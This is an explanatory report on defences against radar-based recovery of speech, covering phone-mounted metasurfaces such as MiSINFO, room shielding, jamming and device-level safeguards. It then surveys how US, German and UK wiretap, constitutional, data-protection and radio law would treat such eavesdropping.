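A radar infers movement from the phase of the echo, so a defence can fake movement by changing the phase. *Spoofing Eavesdroppers with Audio Misinformation* (Shaikhanov, Al-Madi and colleagues, 2025) describes MiSINFO, a phone-mounted system that does this. Its main part is a metasurface, a thin sheet of tiny metal structures whose effect on radio waves changes with the voltage across them. At 77 GHz, a one-degree phase shift is indistinguishable from a movement of about 5 micrometres. The sheet can shift the phase by several degrees thousands of times a second, enough to imitate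 a surface vibrating with speech.

In the first test, a phone played a 12-second message containing a name, a bank account number and a social security number. With MiSINFO off, a speech recogniser transcribed every word from the radar signal. The researchers then applied random voltages to the sheet, which produced false movements several times larger than the real ones. The recogniser then detected no words.

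The researchers also made the sheet imitate a different message, with another name and other numbers, while the phone played the true one. The recogniser returned only the false message. In a longer test, they encoded 1,006 words of the US Declaration of Independence as false speech, and the recogniser made 23 errors, a word error rate of about 2.3%. This rate measures how clearly the false speech came through. The evidence that MiSINFO hides true speech comes from the shorter message, which has about two dozen words.

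Shaikhanov and colleagues prefer false speech to noise because an eavesdropper who receives noise knows that something is wrong and may try another method. But someone could later treat a convincing false conversation as a record of what the phone's owner had heard, a risk that random scrambling avoids.

MiSINFO uses only a few milliwatts and can stay off until a sensitive call. In the tests, the phone was fixed in place half a metre from the radar, and nobody was holding it. The conference reviewers questioned whether an attack under such limited conditions justified the cost and complexity of the defence. Shaikhanov and colleagues reply that the sheet alters the radar wave in the same way at any distance, which is plausible, but they agree that longer-range tests would strengthen the case. They did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it, and acknowledge that such attackers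 might detect it or partly undo its effect.

The sheet protects only the phone it covers. A paper bag beside a phone on loudspeaker would still vibrate, and so would the caller's throat.

### Reflecting surfaces for a whole room

A larger programmable surface could in principle disturb radio sensing across a room. *IRShield* (2021) describes one that randomly changes its reflections. In tests against an attack that used Wi-Fi to detect movement, it reduced the detection rate to 5% or less. According to *PrivyWave* (2025), a study of privacy in heartbeat sensing, another reflector system called *RF-Protect* adds false echoes that resemble people.

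These results don't carry over easily to speech. A person walking produces large, slow changes in the signal, while speech moves a surface by micrometres hundreds of times a second. A reflector that changes slowly would leave many speech frequencies undisturbed. A millimetre-wave radar also separates echoes by distance, so a panel on one side of the room may hardly affect the echo from a box on the other. Chang and colleagues similarly note that one such device had to face the attacker's radar from about 1.2 metres away, and a victim seldom knows where that radar is.

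Newer work tries to block unwanted sensing without stopping the useful kind. *Invisible Walls* (2026) presents PrivISAC, a reflecting surface that switches between settings that affect communication similarly but sensing differently. An authorised receiver knows which setting is active and can correct for it, while an eavesdropper receives a confusing mixture. The researchers built it with ordinary wireless devices and report good protection, but they did not test it on speech. Rice University's *Scientists camouflage heart rate from invasive radar-based surveillance* describes a metasurface that hides heartbeats from radar. The group that developed it includes several of MiSINFO's developers.

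### Shielding and jamming

*Radio2Text* (2023), a study of speech recognition by radar, suggests metal shielding because metal blocks millimetre waves. Shi and colleagues, whose attack worked through a wooden wall 33 centimetres thick, suggest radio-absorbing materials or walls made of several different layers. Ordinary soundproofing is not enough, since Chang and colleagues found that acoustic insulation did not stop the radar from measuring vibration.

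Shielding protects live voices as well as loudspeakers. Experimenters who covered a partition with metal mesh found that the speech recovered through it was too distorted for reliable recognition. However, covering every window, door and gap is expensive, and the shielding also blocks mobile and Wi-Fi signals. Shi and colleagues propose a patterned metal layer that blocks radar frequencies but lets Wi-Fi and Bluetooth through, though they did not build one. Shielding does not help if the radar is already inside the room.

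Jamming means transmitting a signal strong enough to drown out the echo. Basak and colleagues list it as a possible defence but don't test it. The main objection is that a jammer can also disrupt other people's radars. The survey by Han and colleagues describes an experiment in which interference stopped a Tesla Model S's radar from detecting obstacles, so a jammer near a car park could endanger people. Chang and colleagues add that jamming is generally prohibited outside military use (see the next section).

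### Safeguards inside devices with radars

Shi and colleagues suggest designing household devices with a cap on the number of readings their radar takes each second, to limit what an attacker who takes over the radar could capture. Since speech lies mostly above 85 Hz, they argue that a radar limited to fewer than 170 readings a second (twice that frequency) could not capture it. Such a radar could still follow breathing, though it might lose some ability to track fast gestures.

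A low sampling rate does not guarantee privacy, so a cap may not be enough by itself. Chang and colleagues recovered speech from a phone motion sensor that took only 167 readings a second. Without EveGuard, their attack identified 81% of digits and had a word error rate of 21.5%. One likely reason it worked is that, unless the device filters them out first, frequencies above the limit appear in the recording as false low frequencies, which a network can learn to interpret. A distant radar would probably do worse, because in this test the sensor was in the same phone as the loudspeaker and the attacker had ample training data.

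Shi and colleagues also propose adding random noise to the radar's measurements inside the receiver, which would hide tiny, fast vibrations but leave larger movements measurable. The noise would have to be added before the measurements reach any software that an attacker might control. *PrivyWave* likewise notes that if a system removes private information from radar data only after collection, an attacker can avoid it by obtaining the raw signal first. The strongest defence would be a radar chip that releases only a simple result, such as "someone is in the room", and withholds the underlying measurements. Researchers and developers would lose some flexibility, because many useful applications rely on detailed data.

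Shi and colleagues also suggest disconnecting smart devices during sensitive conversations, which is cheaper. This prevents live transmission but interrupts any meeting that needs those devices. Switching them off would be safer, because malware on a disconnected device could store recordings and send them later.

All these measures apply only to the device that contains them, so they can't stop an attacker who brings a separate radar. To detect such a radar, *mmSpyVR* (2024), a study of spying on virtual reality users, proposes that a headset use its own radar to look for unusual signals and warn the wearer. The researchers did not test the idea. Detection is possible in principle because an eavesdropping radar has to transmit, but a narrow beam could miss the detector, and harmless radars in cars and motion sensors could cause false alarms.

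A technical standard could make some of these protections routine by requiring manufacturers to keep detailed radar data on the chip, filter out speech frequencies unless an application needs them, and treat access to the remaining data like access to a microphone. For networks that combine communication with sensing, it could require a method like PrivISAC's, which lets only authorised receivers interpret the reflections. A standard would reach far more devices than a product people have to choose and install, but it would cover only devices made after it took effect.

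### What each group could reasonably do

A household has little reason to buy special equipment, since there is no public record of this attack outside research and spyware is a more likely threat. Keeping phones and smart devices updated protects against spyware and makes any radar in them harder to hijack. For a sensitive call, people can keep the volume low and avoid the loudspeaker. A bank or doctor can send a code or test result in a secure written message instead of reading it aloud.

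The manager of a meeting room can start by choosing an interior room over one with a window or thin partition facing a public area. The loudspeaker should be no louder than necessary and away from lightweight objects. For especially sensitive meetings, the manager can also remove unneeded smart devices. Metal shielding makes sense only where the information would attract a well-equipped spy, and a specialist should test it after installation, because one unshielded window could make it ineffective.

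Device makers can do the most, because their choices protect even people who do not know about the problem. Phone makers can measure how much speech escapes through a phone's body and redesign the earpiece mounting if necessary. Makers of conference systems could test software like EveGuard, including on the large loudspeakers their customers use. Companies that put radars in consumer products can restrict access to raw data without waiting for a standard, and check with real speech that the data their software can still access does not reveal words.

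## What do existing laws prohibit?

No statute, regulation or published court decision appears to mention speech recovery by radar. The closest reference is in *Berger v. New York* (1967), a case about police bugging, where the U.S. Supreme Court noted reports that "electronic rays beamed at walls or glass windows" could catch the vibrations of voices. Radar eavesdropping therefore falls under general laws, which lawmakers mostly wrote with microphones and wiretaps in mind. In the United States and Germany, those laws are broad enough that secretly recovering a private conversation by radar is very probably a crime, but British law leaves a larger gap.

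### The US Wiretap Act

The Wiretap Act of 1968 makes it a federal crime to intercept a private conversation intentionally, or to try to. Its reach depends on three terms in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*:

- An oral communication is speech by someone who shows an expectation that nobody is intercepting it, in circumstances that justify the expectation.
- Interception is "the aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication with a device. The contents include any information about its substance or meaning.
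- A device is anything that "can be used to intercept" a communication, apart from ordinary telephone equipment and hearing aids.

People are normally justified in expecting privacy in a home or office, but not in a jail cell or an open field, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Definitions*.

These definitions don't depend on how the device picks up the speech. Courts have not applied them to radar, but on a plain reading they cover someone who uses it to recover words from the vibration of a paper bag. Even if the radar receives only its own signal, the Act should still apply, because it protects the contents of the conversation however they reach the eavesdropper.

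Before 1986, the Act covered only "aural" acquisition. Congress then added the words "or other", so text that a speech recogniser produces without anyone listening should also count. A poor transcript would be a weak defence, since even a few correct words can count as contents. Even if the network guessed every word, the eavesdropper would still have tried to intercept the speech.

The law is less clear about a remote caller's voice, which a radar aimed at an earpiece picks up. The Act protects phone calls as "wire communications", which it defines to include the voice at "the point of reception". An earpiece is arguably that point, but an eavesdropper could argue that the transmission ends before the earpiece turns it into sound. In that case, the caller's words might still qualify as an oral communication. One of the two categories probably applies, but no court has decided which.

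The federal Wiretap Act generally lets a participant record a conversation or allow someone else to record it. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent. Victims can sue for damages. An attacker who takes over somebody else's radar would probably break computer-hacking laws too.

### Is a general-purpose radar an illegal device?

A separate part of the Act bans certain devices even if nobody uses them. It is a crime to make, sell or possess a device while having reason to know that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secret interception. This test is much narrower than whether a device can be used to intercept. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

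In *United States of America v. John Francis Schweihs*, Judge Roney (1978) wrote for a federal appeals court reviewing a conviction for possessing an illegal device. One night in 1975, two brothers found Schweihs hiding under a car beside an open telephone junction box, with a homemade amplifier nearby. Prosecutors argued that burglars were using the amplifier to listen for a silent alarm at the office next door, and a jury convicted him.

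The appeals court reversed the conviction. The government's experts had agreed that the device was basically an ordinary amplifier, which could also work with radios and record players. Roney accepted that Schweihs may have built it for wiretapping, but held that the ban depends on a device's design, not its use. The Senate report behind the law gives examples of devices Congress meant to ban, such as a microphone disguised as a fountain pen and a transmitter hidden in a martini olive. It adds that a device can be banned even if it has some innocent uses.

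By this test, a radar sold for cars or motion sensing is almost certainly legal to own. A radar disguised as an ornament and supplied with speech-recovery software could well be illegal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition* includes combinations of parts meant to be assembled into an interception device, so selling the radar and the software separately might not avoid the ban. Software alone may also count as an interception device. In 2014 the maker of StealthGenie, a phone-spying app, pleaded guilty to selling one, but a guilty plea sets no precedent for other courts.

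Advertising is a greater risk for sellers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, it is illegal to advertise even an ordinary device for secret interception. A company could therefore legally sell a radar as a motion sensor but commit a crime by advertising it as a way to hear through walls.

### What the US Constitution requires of the police

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a warrant to search a home. It does not apply to private eavesdroppers.

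Early cases depended on whether the police had physically intruded. In 1942 the Supreme Court allowed agents to listen through an office wall with a device pressed against it. In 1961 it ruled against police whose spike microphone had touched a heating duct inside a house. Under that approach, eavesdropping by radar from across the street would probably have been lawful. The Court abandoned the approach in *Katz v. United States* (1967), which held that police had carried out a search by attaching a listening device to the outside of a telephone booth. The device picked up only sound that had already reached the exterior, but the caller had justifiably relied on the booth's privacy.

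The leading case on sensing a home from outside is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana scanned his house from a car with a thermal imager. Part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm, which helped the agents get a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that the scan was itself a search, and that the government presumptively needs a warrant when it uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could not have learned without entering.

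Two arguments that the Court rejected are likely to come up again with radar. The government said that the imager measured only heat leaving the outside of the house. The Court replied that a powerful directional microphone also picks up only sound leaving a house, and that accepting the argument would leave homeowners "at the mercy of advancing technology". The dissenting justices said that the agents had merely drawn inferences from what they measured. The majority answered that through-wall radar also needs analysis before it reveals anything. For speech, this suggests that measuring the vibration is the search, and that the police could not avoid the warrant requirement by using a neural network to recover the words.

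*Kyllo* did not define general public use. The dissenters pointed out that companies already rented out thermal imagers, and called the condition "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy grows as a device spreads. A prosecutor could argue that police no longer need a warrant to use millimetre-wave radars because they are now common in cars, but that argument looks weak for speech. Few people use radar to recover conversations, and *Katz* required a warrant for listening with no exception for common equipment. *Katz* also protects speech outside the home, which *Kyllo* does not address.

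A federal appeals court came closer to the question in *United States of America v. Steven J. Denson* (Gorsuch, 2014). Officers with a warrant to arrest Denson, a fugitive, used a handheld radar to detect breathing and movement inside a house in Wichita, then entered, arrested him and found guns. Judge Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, wrote that using such a radar without a warrant "poses grave Fourth Amendment questions". He did not answer them because the officers had enough other evidence that Denson was at home, including a utility account in his name and a fast-spinning electricity meter.

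The radar also cast doubt on the search that followed the arrest. Officers may look quickly through a house if they reasonably fear that someone dangerous is hiding there, but the radar scan had suggested that only one person was inside. Gorsuch held that police who benefit from a questionable radar scan must also accept results that count against them. However, the court had no evidence of the radar's range or whether the device could distinguish one person from several, so it upheld the search.

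Even with a warrant that satisfies the Constitution, police who want to recover speech by radar would probably have to follow the Wiretap Act's stricter procedure. That procedure allows interception only in investigations of certain crimes and under a judge's supervision.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

Section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code prohibits recording another person's non-public speech without authority, or using an eavesdropping device to listen to speech not meant for the listener. The penalty is up to three years in prison, and attempts are also punishable. The section is not limited to microphones, so it very probably covers a radar that reproduces speech as sound.

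A system that produces only text is a harder case under German law. German courts cannot extend a criminal offence by analogy, and a defendant could argue that a transcript is not a sound recording and that nobody listened to anything. The phrase "or other acquisition" in American law avoids this difficulty.

Germany also bans communications equipment disguised as everyday objects if it is particularly suited to and intended for secret listening. In 2017 the regulator used an earlier version of this rule against Cayla, a talking doll with a hidden microphone. The ban would probably not cover an ordinary motion sensor, because it is not intended for eavesdropping.

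In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes it an offence to intercept a communication while a postal or telecommunications system is transmitting it. Two people talking in a room use no such system, so recovering their words by radar is not interception under this Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers recovering a phone call by radar. In *R v E* (2004), the Court of Appeal interpreted similar wording in an earlier law. It held that police had not intercepted a call when a bug in a car recorded the suspect's side of it, because the bug picked up the voice in the air, independently of the phone system. The same reasoning may apply to sound from an earpiece, but the court did not have to decide that.

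An older offence, in the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006, might fill part of the gap. It prohibits using radio equipment without authority to learn the contents of a message meant for somebody else, even if the message did not travel by radio. The Act's definition of radio use includes detecting the movement of objects, so it covers radar. It is doubtful that a conversation across a table is a "message", though a phone call fits the word better.

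How British law classifies police eavesdropping by radar can depend on how well the radar works. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, listening to a home with a device outside it counts as "intrusive surveillance" only if the device consistently gives information as good as a device inside would. Intrusive surveillance needs approval from an independent judicial commissioner. Speech recovered by radar is currently much worse than a hidden microphone's recording, so police might argue that a less demanding authorisation is enough, even though radar is more likely to attribute words to people that they never said.

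### Data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person, and the UK has a very similar law. A recovered recording or transcript qualifies if someone can link it to the speaker. The information doesn't have to be correct, so if a network's output includes words that were never spoken and they are attributed to a named person, they are that person's data too.

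Anyone who processes such data needs a lawful basis, must normally inform the people concerned, and must take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate. A secret eavesdropper would be unlikely to meet these conditions. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but in *Ryneš* (2014) the EU's highest court refused to apply the exemption to a home security camera that also filmed the street. Aiming a radar at a neighbour's house would probably fall outside the exemption for the same reason.

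These rules may matter more for companies that put radars in household products than for spies. The GDPR requires such companies to build in data protection and collect no more data than they need. A manufacturer would struggle to justify storing detailed vibration data to detect whether a room is occupied. The United States has no general federal equivalent.

### What radio rules control

Radio regulators mainly limit a transmitter's frequency, power and transmission time so that devices don't interfere with one another. The rules that the US regulator, the FCC (2023), adopted for radars around 60 GHz are typical. They encourage uses such as detecting a child left in a hot car, monitoring breathing, and noticing when a driver's eyelids droop. In one part of that band, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) limits an indoor radar to the equivalent of a tenth of a watt. These limits don't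 restrict what software may infer from the reflection, so someone can use a radar that complies with all of them to recover speech.

The FCC's *Prohibition against eavesdropping*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids using an unlicensed radio device to overhear or record private conversations unless all participants consent. FindLaw's *Prohibition against use of a radio device for eavesdropping* reproduces the same ban for licensed equipment. Both rules exempt police acting under lawful authority. They are stricter than the Wiretap Act, under which one participant's consent is usually enough. Neither rule mentions radar, but recovering speech from a reflection seems to fit their wording.

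Another FCC rule, *Technical requirements for through-wall imaging systems* in the Code of Federal Regulations, reserves those systems for police, rescue and fire services. It does not cover the millimetre-wave radars in the speech experiments, because it applies to a type of radar that works below 10.6 GHz.

Jamming is generally illegal even as self-defence. The US Communications Act prohibits deliberate interference with authorised radio communications and the use of transmitters that break FCC rules. A jammer would still be an unapproved transmitter even if an eavesdropper's radar echo did not count as a "communication". Britain also makes deliberate interference an offence. The rules are strict because jammers also disrupt other people's equipment.

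Shielding a room with metal transmits nothing, so these bans don't apply to it. A programmable surface such as MiSINFO is harder to classify. It alters the radar's reflection and isn't a transmitter in the usual sense, but using one to deliberately mislead a car's radar could still break other laws.

### Could a court use the recovered speech?

In the United States, the Wiretap Act generally bars courts and government agencies from receiving as evidence the contents of an illegally intercepted oral or wire communication, or anything derived from them. The ban applies even when a private person did the eavesdropping. It does not cover an employer's internal disciplinary meeting, but an employer who knowingly used an illegal transcript there would commit a separate offence.

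If the interception was lawful, the dispute would be about whether the evidence is reliable. Federal judges admit expert evidence only if it rests on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A prosecutor would have to show how often the system gets words wrong in similar conditions. No published test has measured this for ordinary conversation between live speakers. In August 2025 a committee of the federal courts published a draft rule that would extend this reliability test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness.

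British courts are more willing to admit improperly obtained evidence. In *R v Khan* (1996), the House of Lords allowed a recording from a bug that police had fixed to a house without the owner's knowledge. Judges can still exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair, and intercepted phone calls are mostly inadmissible. If recovering a call from an earpiece's vibration is not legally interception, a jury might be allowed to hear a radar's uncertain reconstruction of a call but not a clear wiretap recording of it.
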